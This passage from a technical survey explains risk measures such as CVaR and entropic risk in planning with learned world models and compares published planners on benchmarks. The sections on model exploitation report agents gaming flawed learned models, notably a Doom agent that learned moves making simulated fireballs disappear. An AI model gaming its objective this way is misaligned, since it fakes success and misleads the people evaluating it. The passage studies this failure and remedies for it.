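- A *variance penalty* scores the plan as E[C] + (θ/2) Var[C], where a larger θ means more caution. The planner uses the mean and variance of the sampled costs.
- *Entropic risk*, also known as exponential risk, is (1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)]. The planner averages exp(θC) over the samples, takes the logarithm and divides by θ.
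- *CVaR* (conditional value at risk) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The planner sorts the sampled costs and averages the αM largest.
- A *chance constraint* requires that the probability of failure stay below a limit δ. The planner counts the share of samples that fail, discards the plans above the limit and picks the one with the lowest average cost from the rest.

| Criterion | Sure cost | Gamble | Choice |
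|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 0.5 | Gamble |
| Variance penalty, θ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.975 | Gamble |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.2 | 1 | 1.39 | Sure cost |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1 | 5 | Sure cost |
| At most a 10% chance of a cost above 5 | 0% | 5% | Gamble |
| At most a 1% chance of a cost above 5 | 0% | 5% | Sure cost |

The variance penalty approximates entropic risk when θ is small. The two differ here because variance doesn't reflect that the gamble's spread is all on the high-cost side. The variance penalty also counts better-than-expected outcomes as risk. With θ = 0.5, an even chance of 10 or 0 scores 5 + 0.25 × 25 = 11.25, which is worse than a sure cost of 10. The penalty's advantage is that the mean and variance stay numerically stable, while the exponentials in entropic risk can overflow, as *A Distributional Framework for Risk-Sensitive End-to-End Planning in Continuous MDPs* (Patton,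 Jeong and colleagues, 2022) points out.

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure but not its severity, so a loss of 1,000 counts the same as a loss of 10 if both are failures. It also requires a definition of failure, which is easy for a collision and harder for a delay.

CVaR needs a careful definition when outcomes come in lumps. Some papers define it as the average of the outcomes at or beyond a percentile. The 90th percentile of the gamble's cost is 0, and the average of all costs of at least 0 is 0.5, which is just the ordinary mean. A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev, which *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) uses for training, avoids the problem:

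CVaR = min over q of { q + E[max(C − q, 0)] / α }.

For the gamble, the minimum is at q = 0, which gives 0.5/0.1 = 5. The formula also lets a planner optimise q and the actions together. The same quantity may be called CVaR at 10% in one paper and CVaR at 90% in another.

A variance penalty requires only the mean and variance of the predicted cost, but the other criteria depend on the shape of the tail. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the gamble gives a CVaR of 4.3 over the worst 10%, close to the true 5. Over the worst 1% it gives 6.3, when the true figure is 10, and it puts the chance of a cost above 9 at 0.005% instead of 5%. A value-equivalent model may predict a single state with a cost of 0.5 for the gamble, and the planner would then have no information about the risk.

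### How few samples reach the tail

A CVaR planner averages cost over only the worst sampled futures, so most samples add little to its estimate. With 128 futures, the worst 10% is about 13 of them, and with 512 futures, the worst 1% is about 5. For a Gaussian cost, estimating CVaR as accurately as the mean takes 3.7 times as many samples for the worst 10% and 21 times as many for the worst 1%.

In the example, a planner that draws 20 futures of the gamble estimates CVaR by averaging the two worst. If none of the 20 has a cost of 10, which happens 36% of the time, the estimate is 0 and the planner takes the gamble. With 50 futures, this happens 8% of the time.

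Sample estimates of CVaR and of entropic risk (for positive θ) also understate the risk on average. With 20 futures, the average estimate of the gamble's CVaR is 4.5 instead of 5. Sampling can similarly understate the risk in a chance constraint, since a plan with no failures in 128 futures could still have a failure probability as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence).

Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues say in *RAP* that this underestimation can make a robot overconfident even if its planner is designed to be robust. They therefore train the forecaster to produce dangerous futures more often than they really happen. The planner can then use an ordinary average over a few samples from the biased forecast in place of the risk measure.

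### Exponential cost with Gaussian noise

Planning on the mean fails under a risk-sensitive objective, even with a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise that the action does not influence, conditions under which certainty equivalence is otherwise exact.

Suppose a robot is a distance x from its target and moves by u, so that its next position is x + u + w, where the noise w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². The cost is q(x + u + w)² + ru². If m = x + u is the mean next position, the entropic risk works out as

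qm² / (1 − 2θqσ²) + ru² + a constant.

The constant does not depend on u. The planner therefore faces the ordinary problem with the weight q replaced by

q / (1 − 2θqσ²).

This weight depends on the noise, so the best action does too. Let q, r, x and σ² all be 1. The risk-neutral planner minimises (1 + u)² + u² and chooses u = −1/2. With θ = 0.25 the new weight is 2, so the risk-averse planner minimises 2(1 + u)² + u² and chooses u = −2/3. It uses more control to stay away from positions where bad noise would lead to a very high cost.

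When θ is 0.5 or more, the problem has no finite solution. The exponential of the cost grows like exp(θqw²), while the Gaussian probability density of w shrinks like exp(−w²/2σ²), so the average is infinite for every action if θq is at least 1/(2σ²). Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, uses the term *neurotic breakdown* for a level of risk aversion so high that no plan is acceptable. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the corresponding condition for longer trajectories. A planner that estimates entropic risk from samples cannot detect this problem from its estimate alone, because the average over any finite set of samples is finite.

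In a multi-step problem, the same replacement happens at every stage of the backward calculation. *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* (2021) gives the matrix form, which adds the noise covariance to the inverse of the usual cost matrix. In the linear example with cost x² + u² per step, the risk-neutral rule was u = −0.618x regardless of the noise. With noise of variance 1 and θ = 0.125, the best rule over a long horizon is u = −0.758x. The breakdown also happens at a smaller θ, 0.25 instead of 0.5, because the later costs add to the exponent.

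### One trajectory with adversarial noise

A planner can still find the best action from a single trajectory in this setting, provided that it does not use the mean. Whittle, in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (1981), proved that a modified certainty equivalence holds under the exponential criterion and that the best control is still linear. The planner imagines an opponent, "nature", who picks the noise to maximise

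q(x + u + w)² + ru² − w² / (2θσ²).

The last term penalizes implausible noise. As θ shrinks to zero, the penalty becomes prohibitive, the worst-case noise w goes to zero, and the method reduces to ordinary planning on the mean.

In the example with θ = 0.25, the penalty on nature's choice of noise w is 2w². If the planner chooses u = −2/3, the mean next position is 1/3, and nature's best reply is w = 1/3. Conversely, if the noise is fixed at 1/3, an ordinary planner minimises (4/3 + u)² + u² and chooses u = −2/3, which is the right action. *iRiSC* (2021), which applies the idea to robots with imperfect sensors, explains that the planner's minimisation and nature's choice can come in either order. If θ is negative, nature chooses noise that helps the planner, so the planner acts as if the noise will be favourable.

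Moehle extends the method to linear systems with limits on states and actions, any convex cost, and noise that need not be Gaussian. In this setting, the single adversarial trajectory gives only a lower bound on the best achievable risk, so his planner is a heuristic. He tested it on a simulated 5 kWh home battery over two days, with electricity at 15 cents per kWh at night and 40 in the afternoon. The ordinary planner charged the battery partly in the morning and left the rest to afternoon sunshine. The risk-averse planner filled the battery in the morning because it planned for a lack of afternoon sunshine. It had fewer very expensive outcomes at about the same average cost.

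When the future has distinct branches, the worst case is a change in their probabilities, which no single future can represent. For the gamble with θ = 0.2, entropic risk is the maximum, over reweightings of the two outcomes, of the average cost minus a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. The maximizing reweighting raises the chance of the loss from 5% to 28%. CVaR has a similar form, which *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes as a perturbation of the process that generates the outcomes. For the worst 10%, the reweighting may multiply any outcome's probability by at most 10. This raises the chance of the loss from 5% to 50%, so for a loss of 10, CVaR is 0.5 × 10 = 5. A planner can do this calculation directly if its model gives explicit branches and their weights.

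### Risk measures that change their mind

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as *time-consistent* if the rest of it is still optimal at every later stage, whatever has happened so far. Minimising average cost has this property, but recomputing CVaR at every step, the natural approach in model predictive control, does not.

Suppose a delivery robot takes a lift that breaks down with probability 0.1. A breakdown costs 20, and the robot then chooses between a safe corridor that always costs 1 and a shortcut that costs 0 with probability 0.95 and 10 with probability 0.05. If the lift works, the total cost is 0.

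At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those in which the lift breaks down. The CVaR of the whole trip is 20 + 0.5 = 20.5 with the shortcut and 21 with the corridor, so the robot plans to use the shortcut. Once the lift has broken down, the robot recomputes CVaR for the remaining costs. It is now 5 for the shortcut and 1 for the corridor, so the robot takes the corridor.

The reversal can also make the first decision worse. If the stairs had a CVaR of 20.8, the robot would choose the lift, expecting 20.5, but end up with 21. According to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011), such inconsistency also prevents the use of dynamic programming, which solves a problem one stage at a time.

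One remedy is to keep track of the original goal. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) adds a running threshold to the state, which starts at the q of the CVaR formula and changes as rewards arrive. In the lift example, the planner starts with a threshold of 5 and subtracts each cost it incurs, so after the breakdown the threshold is −15. All further costs then lie beyond the threshold and count equally, so the robot minimises the average cost and takes the shortcut, as planned. Equivalently, the planner can change the fraction over time, from the worst 10% at the start to all outcomes after a breakdown. A controller that replans has to carry the threshold forward instead of resetting it.

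Another remedy is *nested* CVaR, which applies CVaR at each step to a cost that includes the risk of later steps. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) contrasts this with *precommitted* CVaR, which always judges risk from the initial state. In the lift example, the nested version plans from the start to use the corridor and correctly predicts 21.

Nested CVaR can be extremely cautious over many steps. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a cost of 10.

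| Score for the ten steps | Value |
|---|---|
| Average total cost | 5 |
| CVaR of the total, worst 10% | 19.9 |
| Nested CVaR, worst 10% at every step | 50 |

About one run in 16,000 has a total of 50 or more. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) recommend time-consistent measures for robots. They concede that these measures are harder to interpret than the risk of a total, and they leave open whether the conflict can be avoided.

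Entropic risk mostly avoids the need to track past costs. Since exp(θ(a + b)) = exp(θa) × exp(θb), past costs multiply every option's score by the same factor and don't change the choice. Discounting complicates planning again. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) shows that exact planning then requires multiplying the risk parameter by the discount factor at each step. With a discount of 0.9, the parameter falls to 35% of its starting value after ten steps. Keeping it fixed makes the planner too cautious, and the worst-case error grows with the horizon.

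### Planners that use risk measures

RAPTOR, by Patton and colleagues, is an early general planner that can use any of several risk measures. It computes each next state as a fixed function of the state, the action and a random number drawn beforehand. The total cost of a sampled future then varies smoothly with the actions, so the planner can improve all the actions at once by following the gradient. The risk measure sets each sample's weight. A risk-neutral planner weights all samples equally, entropic risk gives the worst samples more weight, and CVaR uses only the samples in the tail.

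Patton and colleagues tested RAPTOR on navigation past a zone of high noise, on water levels in five connected reservoirs, and on heating five rooms. In the navigation task, the risk-neutral plan went straight through the noisy zone and more often than not failed to reach the goal, while the risk-averse plans went around it. Solving each problem took less than three minutes on an ordinary computer. CVaR was harder to optimise in the heating task at some settings, perhaps because it discards so many samples. Patton and colleagues gave RAPTOR the true dynamics instead of a learned model, and it followed fixed action sequences without replanning.

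*RiskZero* (2026) brings risk measures to the MuZero family. It predicts distributions of rewards and values, where MuZero predicts only averages, and adds a distribution of the return accumulated so far. During search it samples returns for a path by summing draws from these three distributions, then sorts the results and gives more weight to the worst. Including the past return makes the score cover the whole trajectory, for the same reason that the robot in the lift needed its threshold. RiskZero outperformed earlier risk-sensitive methods on image-based tasks and larger combinatorial problems, with less experience.

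The model's transitions are still deterministic, like MuZero's. It represents the spread of outcomes only in the predicted returns, so the search cannot plan a different response to each outcome. Convergence is guaranteed only for stationary policies, which do not change over time. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker et al., 2025) found that deterministic models can be enough to predict accurate values, but that calibrated stochastic models still have advantages.

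*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2026) presents two algorithms that keep random transitions in the search tree and store a distribution of returns for each action. One sorts the returns into fixed bins, and the other keeps them as weighted points. Both choose actions by nested CVaR, and the error in the estimated value at the root shrinks as 1/√n after n rollouts. Fixed bins add an error proportional to their width divided by the tail fraction, so a planner that uses the worst 10% of returns has ten times the rounding error of one that uses the mean.

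In five simulated tasks with a tempting but dangerous option, such as a short path beside a cliff, both algorithms had better worst-case returns and fewer catastrophes than searches that store only averages. The ordinary searches were competitive on average return. Trinh and colleagues planned with nested CVaR but scored the results by a different measure, the CVaR of the whole return. They left learned dynamics to future work.

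#### A driving system that scores predicted violations

*Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses "risk" in a different sense. Its system, RaWMPC, compares 10 candidate action sequences and predicts a single 10-step future for each. A decoder estimates the probability of each kind of violation at every step. The cost of a step is the sum of these probabilities, weighted by severity, minus the progress towards the destination. The severity weights are 10 for leaving the lane, 15 for disobeying a traffic sign and 30 for a collision, so a 5% chance of a collision cancels 1.5 units of progress. The weight given to each step's cost halves from one step to the next until it reaches one eighth.

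This is an average cost with heavy penalties, so RaWMPC is risk-neutral in the sense used here. Its world model trains on squared error and predicts something close to the mean future. A single prediction can still give a probability, since a probability is the average of a yes-or-no feature, as in the pillar example. But it isn't enough to compute CVaR, because separate probabilities for each step don't show whether a 5% crash probability at one step and 5% at the next refer to the same crash or two different ones.

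| System | Driving score (Bench2Drive) | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| RaWMPC | 88.31 | 70.48% |
| HiP-AD, the best earlier system in the comparison | 86.77 | 69.09% |
| RaWMPC without comparing candidates | 61.35 | 30.98% |
| RaWMPC with a 5-step horizon | 74.98 | 49.52% |
| RaWMPC with a 15-step horizon | 82.34 | 62.38% |

Bench2Drive runs in a driving simulator that responds to the car. On NAVSIM, which uses recorded real-world driving, RaWMPC scored 91.3, compared with 90.3 for the best earlier system and 94.8 for human drivers. The difference from comparing candidates was much larger than the margin over HiP-AD.

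The model predicted 99% of pedestrian collisions, but only 52% of its pedestrian warnings were correct. It predicted 84% of vehicle collisions, and 62% of its vehicle warnings were correct. Sun and colleagues argue that false alarms are preferable to missed hazards, but false alarms also make a planner that weighs risk against progress brake needlessly.

### Trusting the modelled tail

All these methods take the tail of the cost distribution from the learned model, which has the least data there. A risk measure also magnifies errors in the tail. If the model gives the gamble's loss of 10 a probability p of up to 10%, the average cost is 10p and the CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is 100p. An error of one percentage point in p therefore moves the average by 0.1 and the CVaR by 1. If the model estimates p at 0.5% when it is really 5%, the estimated CVaR is 0.5 instead of 5, and the cautious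 planner takes the gamble.

The adversarial form of CVaR provides part of the reply. Minimising CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes also minimises the highest average cost under any model that gives no outcome more than ten times its predicted probability. In the example, the estimated CVaR of 0.5 equals the true average cost, so the planner was protected against the error in the average but not the error in the tail. This protection fails if the learned model gives a possible outcome zero probability, since a tenfold increase leaves it at zero.

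Another approach is to collect data about the tail deliberately. Sun and colleagues train RaWMPC in a simulator, where it executes some of the action sequences it predicts to be worst. The share of these sequences in its model-guided practice rises to 30%. When they replaced the bad sequences with more good ones, the driving score fell from 88.31 to 83.86 and the success rate from 70.5% to 61.7%. The method depends on a simulator in which crashes are harmless and realistic enough to learn from.

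A planner can also treat randomness in the world differently from uncertainty in its model. *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization* (2022) plans with an ensemble of learned stochastic networks and probabilistic safety constraints. Its planner is pessimistic about randomness and optimistic where the networks disagree, and the experiments indicate that separating the two is essential. This optimism helps a robot that is still learning, because it leads the robot to collect the data its model lacks, but it would send a robot carrying passengers towards the situations where its model is most uncertain.

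## Errors in the learned model, and comparisons in trained systems

A planner that samples thousands of futures from an inaccurate model gets a precise but wrong estimate of how well a plan will perform. Searching for a good plan makes this worse, because the planner is more likely to choose a bad plan when model errors make it look good. This is called *model exploitation*, and it affects planners whether they use one predicted future or many.

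### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on recorded data from five simulated tasks and planned with them, replanning at least 50 times a second. In one task, a cup has to catch a ball. The learned model correctly predicted that the ball would hit the cup for ordinary action sequences, but the planner found sequences for which the predicted ball passed through the bottom of the cup. In another task, a humanoid has to stand. The planner found actions that made the predicted body float in midair, and none of the learned models worked on that task. Replanning did not fix this, since each new search used the same faulty model.

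Lutter and colleagues also compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it received. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the simulator itself as its model. With learned models it often did, and for the humanoid it did so at almost every step.

More rollouts don't correct this optimism. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's error in each plan's cost is random with a standard deviation of 1. Even with unlimited rollouts, the planner picks the plan whose cost the model underestimates most, by 3.24 on average. If the planner instead averages the predictions of five models with independent errors, the average underestimate falls to 3.24/√5 = 1.45. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the average underestimate is still 2.5.

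A smaller prediction error does not necessarily make a model harder to exploit. In the ball task, only models with coarse time steps earned a high reward, although their prediction error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. Lutter and colleagues explain that the ball's exact path after a collision hardly matters, as long as the model does not let the ball pass through the cup.

### Adding randomness: the Doom experiment

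An early experiment showed that randomness in the model can limit exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent dodges them by moving left or right. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100.

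The world model learned from games played at random. It compressed each image to 64 numbers and predicted the next 64 with a mixture of five Gaussians. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the agent's 1,088 parameters so that the agent would survive as long as possible in the model. In the first attempts, the agent found a way of moving that, in some games, stopped the model's monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes such an agent as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

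Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was a *temperature* τ, which controls how random the model's predictions are. The usual scheme for mixture networks raises each branch weight πₖ to the power 1/τ, renormalizes the weights, and multiplies each standard deviation by √τ. A temperature of 1 leaves the predictions unchanged. The second column below applies this formula to a branch with an original probability of 10%, such as a monster firing.

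| Temperature | Probability of a 10% branch | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 in 10 billion | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 1.2% | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 10% | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 13% | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 16% | 732 | 753 |

In the real game, an agent that moved at random scored 210, and the best earlier result was 820. At a temperature of 0.1, the model almost always produces the most likely outcome at each step. Its monsters never fired, so any way of moving got a nearly perfect score in the model and the agent learned nothing useful. Training in this model failed in the same way as planning on the most likely future.

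At a temperature of 1, the agent scored higher in the model than in the real game. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the agent trained in it got the highest real score. At 1.30, the average real score fell, but the standard deviation dropped from 556 to 139.

Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature only by testing in the real game. They report one average per temperature, so part of the difference between 868 and 1,092 may come from chance in training. Extra randomness does not always lead to more cautious behavior. It made Doom harder because the rare events there were dangerous, but it also makes rare good events more likely. For example, a temperature of 1.15 would raise a gamble's chance of winning from 30% to 32%.

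### Sampling over models

Raising the temperature adds the same kind of noise everywhere, even where the model is accurate, whereas an *ensemble*, a set of models trained separately for the same task, adds variety mainly where the training data allow the models' predictions to differ.

Chua and colleagues used this idea in a planner called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which has five neural networks, each trained on its own random resample of the recorded data. Each network outputs a Gaussian, whose spread represents randomness in the environment. Differences between the networks represent uncertainty due to limited data. A single network's spread is not a reliable sign that a situation is unlike the training data, because its value can be arbitrary in such situations. The planner simulates 20 futures for each candidate action sequence and averages their rewards.

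Chua and colleagues tried two ways of combining the networks:

- *TS1* draws a network at random for each future and draws again at every step.
- *TS∞* gives each future one network and keeps it until the end.

Suppose a robot is on a floor that may slope left or right, and an ensemble of two networks predicts its motion. One network predicts a drift of 0.1 metres to the right at each step, and the other predicts the same drift to the left. TS∞ uses the same network throughout each future, so after ten steps the robot is 1 metre to the right in half of the futures and 1 metre to the left in the other half. TS1 picks a network at random at each step, so most of the drifts cancel, and the final position has a standard deviation of 0.32 metres. If there is a drop 0.75 metres to the right, the probability of ending beyond it is 50% with TS∞ and 1.1% with TS1. TS∞ is right here, because the slope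 is the same at every step.

TS∞ also lets the planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If wheel slip adds random movement with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per step, the variance after ten steps is 0.1 square metres within each network and 1 square metre between the networks. Driving on the floor would reveal the slope and remove the variance between networks, but the variance from wheel slip would remain.

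Chua and colleagues compared these methods, along with planning on the mean, on four simulated tasks, including a running robot called the half-cheetah. The choice of model mattered more than the method of simulating futures. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart, and a single deterministic network did worst. With the same type of model, sampling futures brought only minor improvements over simpler methods. Moment matching, which keeps a single Gaussian at each step, was competitive on low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on the half-cheetah.

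PETS matched the best methods that learn without a model, using far less data. On the half-cheetah task it needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic, one of those methods. But much of the advantage came from training the model to represent uncertainty, and little from sampling that uncertainty during planning. According to Lutter and colleagues, most experiments of this type use deterministic environments. There, each action has only one outcome, so the main uncertainty is about the model, and averaging over several models already reduces the model's errors.

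Using an ensemble of models does not stop the planner from exploiting model errors. In tests by Lutter and colleagues, an ensemble doubled the reward of deterministic models on the ball task and raised it by up to 20% on the other solvable tasks, with little gain beyond five members. The planner still found impossible plans for the humanoid.

### Planning as if one drawn model were true

An agent can also draw a single model from the ensemble, plan as if it were correct, and draw again later. This is *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. Posterior sampling, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, applies Thompson sampling to whole episodes.

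A planner that averages over an ensemble of learned models may never find out whether an uncertain option is better. Suppose a robot makes the same trip on 20 days. The usual corridor always has a cost of 2. A newly laid floor has a cost of 0 if it grips and 4 if it is slippery, and three of the ten models in the ensemble predict that it grips. The floor's average cost over the models is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the planner takes the corridor every day, for a total cost of 40, and never tests the floor.

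A robot that samples one model each morning has a 30% chance each day of trying the new floor, until it has driven on it once and knows whether it grips. If the floor grips (probability 0.3), the robot loses nothing on later trips. If not, it loses 2 once and returns to the corridor. Its expected total loss is about 31.

For a single trip, drawing one model is worse than averaging, with an expected cost of 0.3 × 2.8 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.24, compared with 2 for the corridor. A robot can recover this difference if it learns from the outcome and acts again, but not if it acts only once. The extra cost can also be unacceptable if the wrong model leads to a crash. Thompson sampling and TS∞ can use the same ensemble, but TS∞ uses every model to choose an action, whereas Thompson sampling uses only one.

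### Deterministic and stochastic models on the same tasks

Experiments with PlaNet seemed to show that a model has to represent chance. Hafner and colleagues tested a purely deterministic version of its world model, a purely stochastic version, and one that combined the two, on six simulated tasks that the agent saw only through a camera.

The combined model did best on all six tasks. Its deterministic part carries information forward over many steps, which is difficult if every part of the state is random. The stochastic part mattered even more, because the agent did not learn without it. Hafner and colleagues suggest this may be because the tasks looked random to an agent that could not see the full starting state, and because the noise added a safety margin to the plans, as the temperature did in Doom.

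PlaNet drew one trajectory for each candidate action sequence and scored 1,000 sequences in each of 10 rounds. Hafner and colleagues found one trajectory per sequence sufficient and preferred to use the computation on more candidates. The planner then used the average of the 100 best sequences, which reduces the effect of a single lucky draw. PlaNet scored 662 on the half-cheetah task, about the same as the 656 that a planner got with the true simulator. It did worse than that planner on some other tasks, such as spinning an object with a finger (700 against 825).

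Lutter and colleagues showed that the comparison depends on how researchers train the deterministic model. When training penalised the error of only one predicted step at a time, stochastic ensembles did better than deterministic ones, as Chua and colleagues also found. *Multi-step training* feeds the model's output back into it for several steps and penalises the error at each one, so the model learns to limit the growth of its own errors. Deterministic ensembles trained this way matched or beat the stochastic ones.

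Training on three to five steps worked best, even though the planner looked much further ahead. Training on more than ten steps kept reducing the prediction error, but the reward dropped on two of the tasks. The deterministic ensembles also did better when the task changed or the planner replanned less often. Stochastic models needed noise in their training inputs to work well on some tasks.

These tasks do not test whether a planner should consider several outcomes, because the simulators were deterministic and the models received enough measurements to determine the full physical state, apart from the robot's absolute position. Any advantage of a stochastic model there comes from making errors harder to exploit. PlaNet's tasks were closer to a real test because the camera did not always show the full state. For example, a cart could move out of view. But the comparison did not include a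 deterministic model trained on several steps in the way Lutter and colleagues later recommended, so PlaNet's result does not show that every deterministic model would have failed.

### What extra denoising steps add

A diffusion model can produce one specific future if it removes the noise in many steps, but in a single step it produces something close to the mean of the possible futures. At each step, a network trained with squared error estimates the average of all the clean outcomes that fit its noisy input. The first input is pure noise, which fits every outcome, so the first estimate is roughly the overall average.

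In the pillar example, where a robot ends up near −1 with probability 0.6 and near +1 with probability 0.4, that average is −0.2, inside the pillar. If the model removes only part of the noise, the next input partly indicates which branch to follow. Suppose the value is −0.5 and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.7. The left branch then has a probability of about 92%, and the new average is about −0.8. Further steps bring the value close to −1. If the value is +0.5 instead, the new average is about +0.7, and the process ends on the right.

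*Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) shows this effect in the Atari game Boxing with a model called DIAMOND. The model receives the agent's actions as input, so it predicts the agent's boxer correctly with one denoising step or several. The opponent's moves are unpredictable, so he appears as a blur of his possible positions with one step and sharply in one position with several. His position affects the score because a punch lands only if he is in reach. An agent trained inside DIAMOND scored 86.9 after two hours of play, compared with 12.1 for a human and 79.7 for the best of the other world models tested. These scores compare whole systems, so they do not isolate the benefit of the extra steps.

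Lindenberg and Chitta (2026), in *Valdi*, tested the number of steps directly in a planner. Their system uses a diffusion model to predict a short latent trajectory for each candidate action sequence, and a value function to estimate the reward after that. The baseline uses a deterministic network instead of the diffusion model and is otherwise the same. The task is CarRacing, in which a car follows a randomly generated track and can't see the part ahead. They trained each system twice and tested it on 100 fixed tracks.

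With one denoising step, Valdi drove as well as the baseline. With more steps, its predicted futures varied much more, measured by how different the final images looked across 100 futures for the same actions. Its driving scores fell slightly, but the drop was within the variation between training runs. The experiment used only two runs in one simple environment, so it cannot establish that variety makes planning worse, but variety produced no visible improvement there.

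Lindenberg and Chitta give two possible reasons. They trained the planning system with one-step predictions, so using more steps afterwards creates a mismatch with training. The search method also had no good way to use the extra variation. Their planner scores each candidate on one generated trajectory, so when futures vary more, it is more likely to choose a candidate because of a lucky trajectory.

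The hidden track could turn left or right, and the direction affects how the car should steer. But the planner looks only 15 frames ahead and replans every few frames. Most bends probably come into view before the car has to commit to a direction, so a wrong guess about the distant track is easy to correct.

Valdi's one-step predictions usually showed a single track, although a one-step prediction should be close to an average. The image decoder may explain this. Lindenberg and Chitta trained it only on latent states of real images, so it may turn an averaged latent state into one realistic track.

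They also compared the value of each imagined state with the value of the state the car actually reached. Both systems overestimated the value, and by more the further ahead they planned. One step ahead, Valdi overestimated it by 1.53 and the baseline by 0.62. Five steps ahead, the overestimates were 3.52 and 3.65, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### Evidence for models with several outcomes

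Among these comparisons, the clearest gain for a multimodal model comes from training a policy rather than from planning. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to generate extra training data for a reinforcement learning agent. For each recorded transition, the model produces several possible next states from different random inputs, and training moves only the closest one towards the state that occurred. When the same state and action can lead to different outcomes, different random inputs can learn to produce different ones, whereas squared-error training on a single output would push it to a point between them.

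WIMLE uses seven such models and weights each generated transition by 1/(σ + 1), where σ is the spread of the predictions across models and random inputs. For example, a spread of 3 gives a weight of 0.25. Real data always has a weight of 1.

Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested the system on 40 simulated control tasks with 10 random seeds each. Overall, it did better than strong methods, both those that use world models and those that don't. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a humanoid robot, it solved 8 of 14, and the best competitor solved 5.

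To isolate the effect of multimodality, an ablation replaced the multimodal model with a single-Gaussian one and kept everything else the same, including the weighting. The multimodal version did significantly better on a humanoid running task. Its weights also rose as the agent collected data, while the Gaussian's stayed nearly flat. Removing the weights from the multimodal version slowed learning, and early in training the agent could do worse than one with no world model.

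The humanoid comparison shows that a richer distribution can help even when a task has little real randomness. A humanoid's movements change abruptly when a foot touches the ground, so two nearly identical states can lead to clearly different next states. With limited data, a model treats this as one state with two possible outcomes. A single Gaussian averages the two into a state that may be physically implausible, and later predictions build on that error. However, the comparison covers only one task and the agent never plans with the model, so it does not show whether a planner would gain from sampling more futures at decision time.

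#### Six futures instead of one

In *Branch-JEPA*, Song, Xing and colleagues (2026) changed a JEPA world model so that it predicts six latent futures and a probability for each. They tested it on Argoverse 2, a collection of recorded traffic scenes. The model sees five seconds of movement and a map, and predicts a road user's next six seconds. Each scene contains only one recorded future, but a driver approaching a junction may turn or go straight, so the model has to represent the alternatives.

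The table compares four models on 24,988 held-out scenes, with five seeds each. Besides the energy score, it gives the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities that the road user stops, goes straight, turns left or turns right. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Energy score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One latent future | 2.843 | 0.121 |
| One latent future, decoded into six paths | 2.114 | 0.096 |
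| Six latent futures, each decoded separately | 2.077 | 0.092 |
| Mixture density network with six components | 2.383 | 0.101 |

Allowing six outputs reduced the energy score by 26%. Moving the branches into the latent state reduced it by a further 2%. Song and colleagues scored the mixture network only on the centres of its components, without sampling the spread around them, so they did not test the full mixture. The extra branches required little computation. A batch of 64 scenes took 2.89 milliseconds with six latent futures and 2.41 with one.

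The most likely of the six paths was on average 2.47 metres from the real one. A path drawn at random according to the six probabilities would have been 2.79 metres away on average. A car that needs a single best guess therefore does better with the most likely path than with a random one. A car that has to avoid a collision needs the unlikely paths too, but the test did not include a car that makes decisions, so it did not measure how much the better distribution would reduce collisions.

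Song and colleagues also built graphs of predicted moves in simulated mazes and checked whether they contained a valid route. In a maze with portals that send the agent to a random exit, 19.2% of the branching model's graphs contained a valid route, compared with 3.9% for the mixture network and 3.5% for the model with one future. The random exit clearly matters for planning there, because it can lead to a dead end. But a route through a portal may work only if the agent gets the right exit, so a planner that searches the graph could make the same mistake as FF-Replan with all outcomes. The single-future model had the highest precision, with 62% to 90% of its predicted moves correct, compared with 49% to 56% for the branching model. Neither precision nor the share of graphs with a valid route measures how often an agent would reach its goal.

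### Strong planners with one latent future

Many successful planners nevertheless predict one next latent state for each action. TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023, learned 104 simulated control tasks with one set of training settings. Its dynamics model is deterministic, and a learned value function estimates the reward beyond a short planning horizon. WIMLE did better than TD-MPC2 overall on the tasks that Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested, but the two systems differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of determinism alone.

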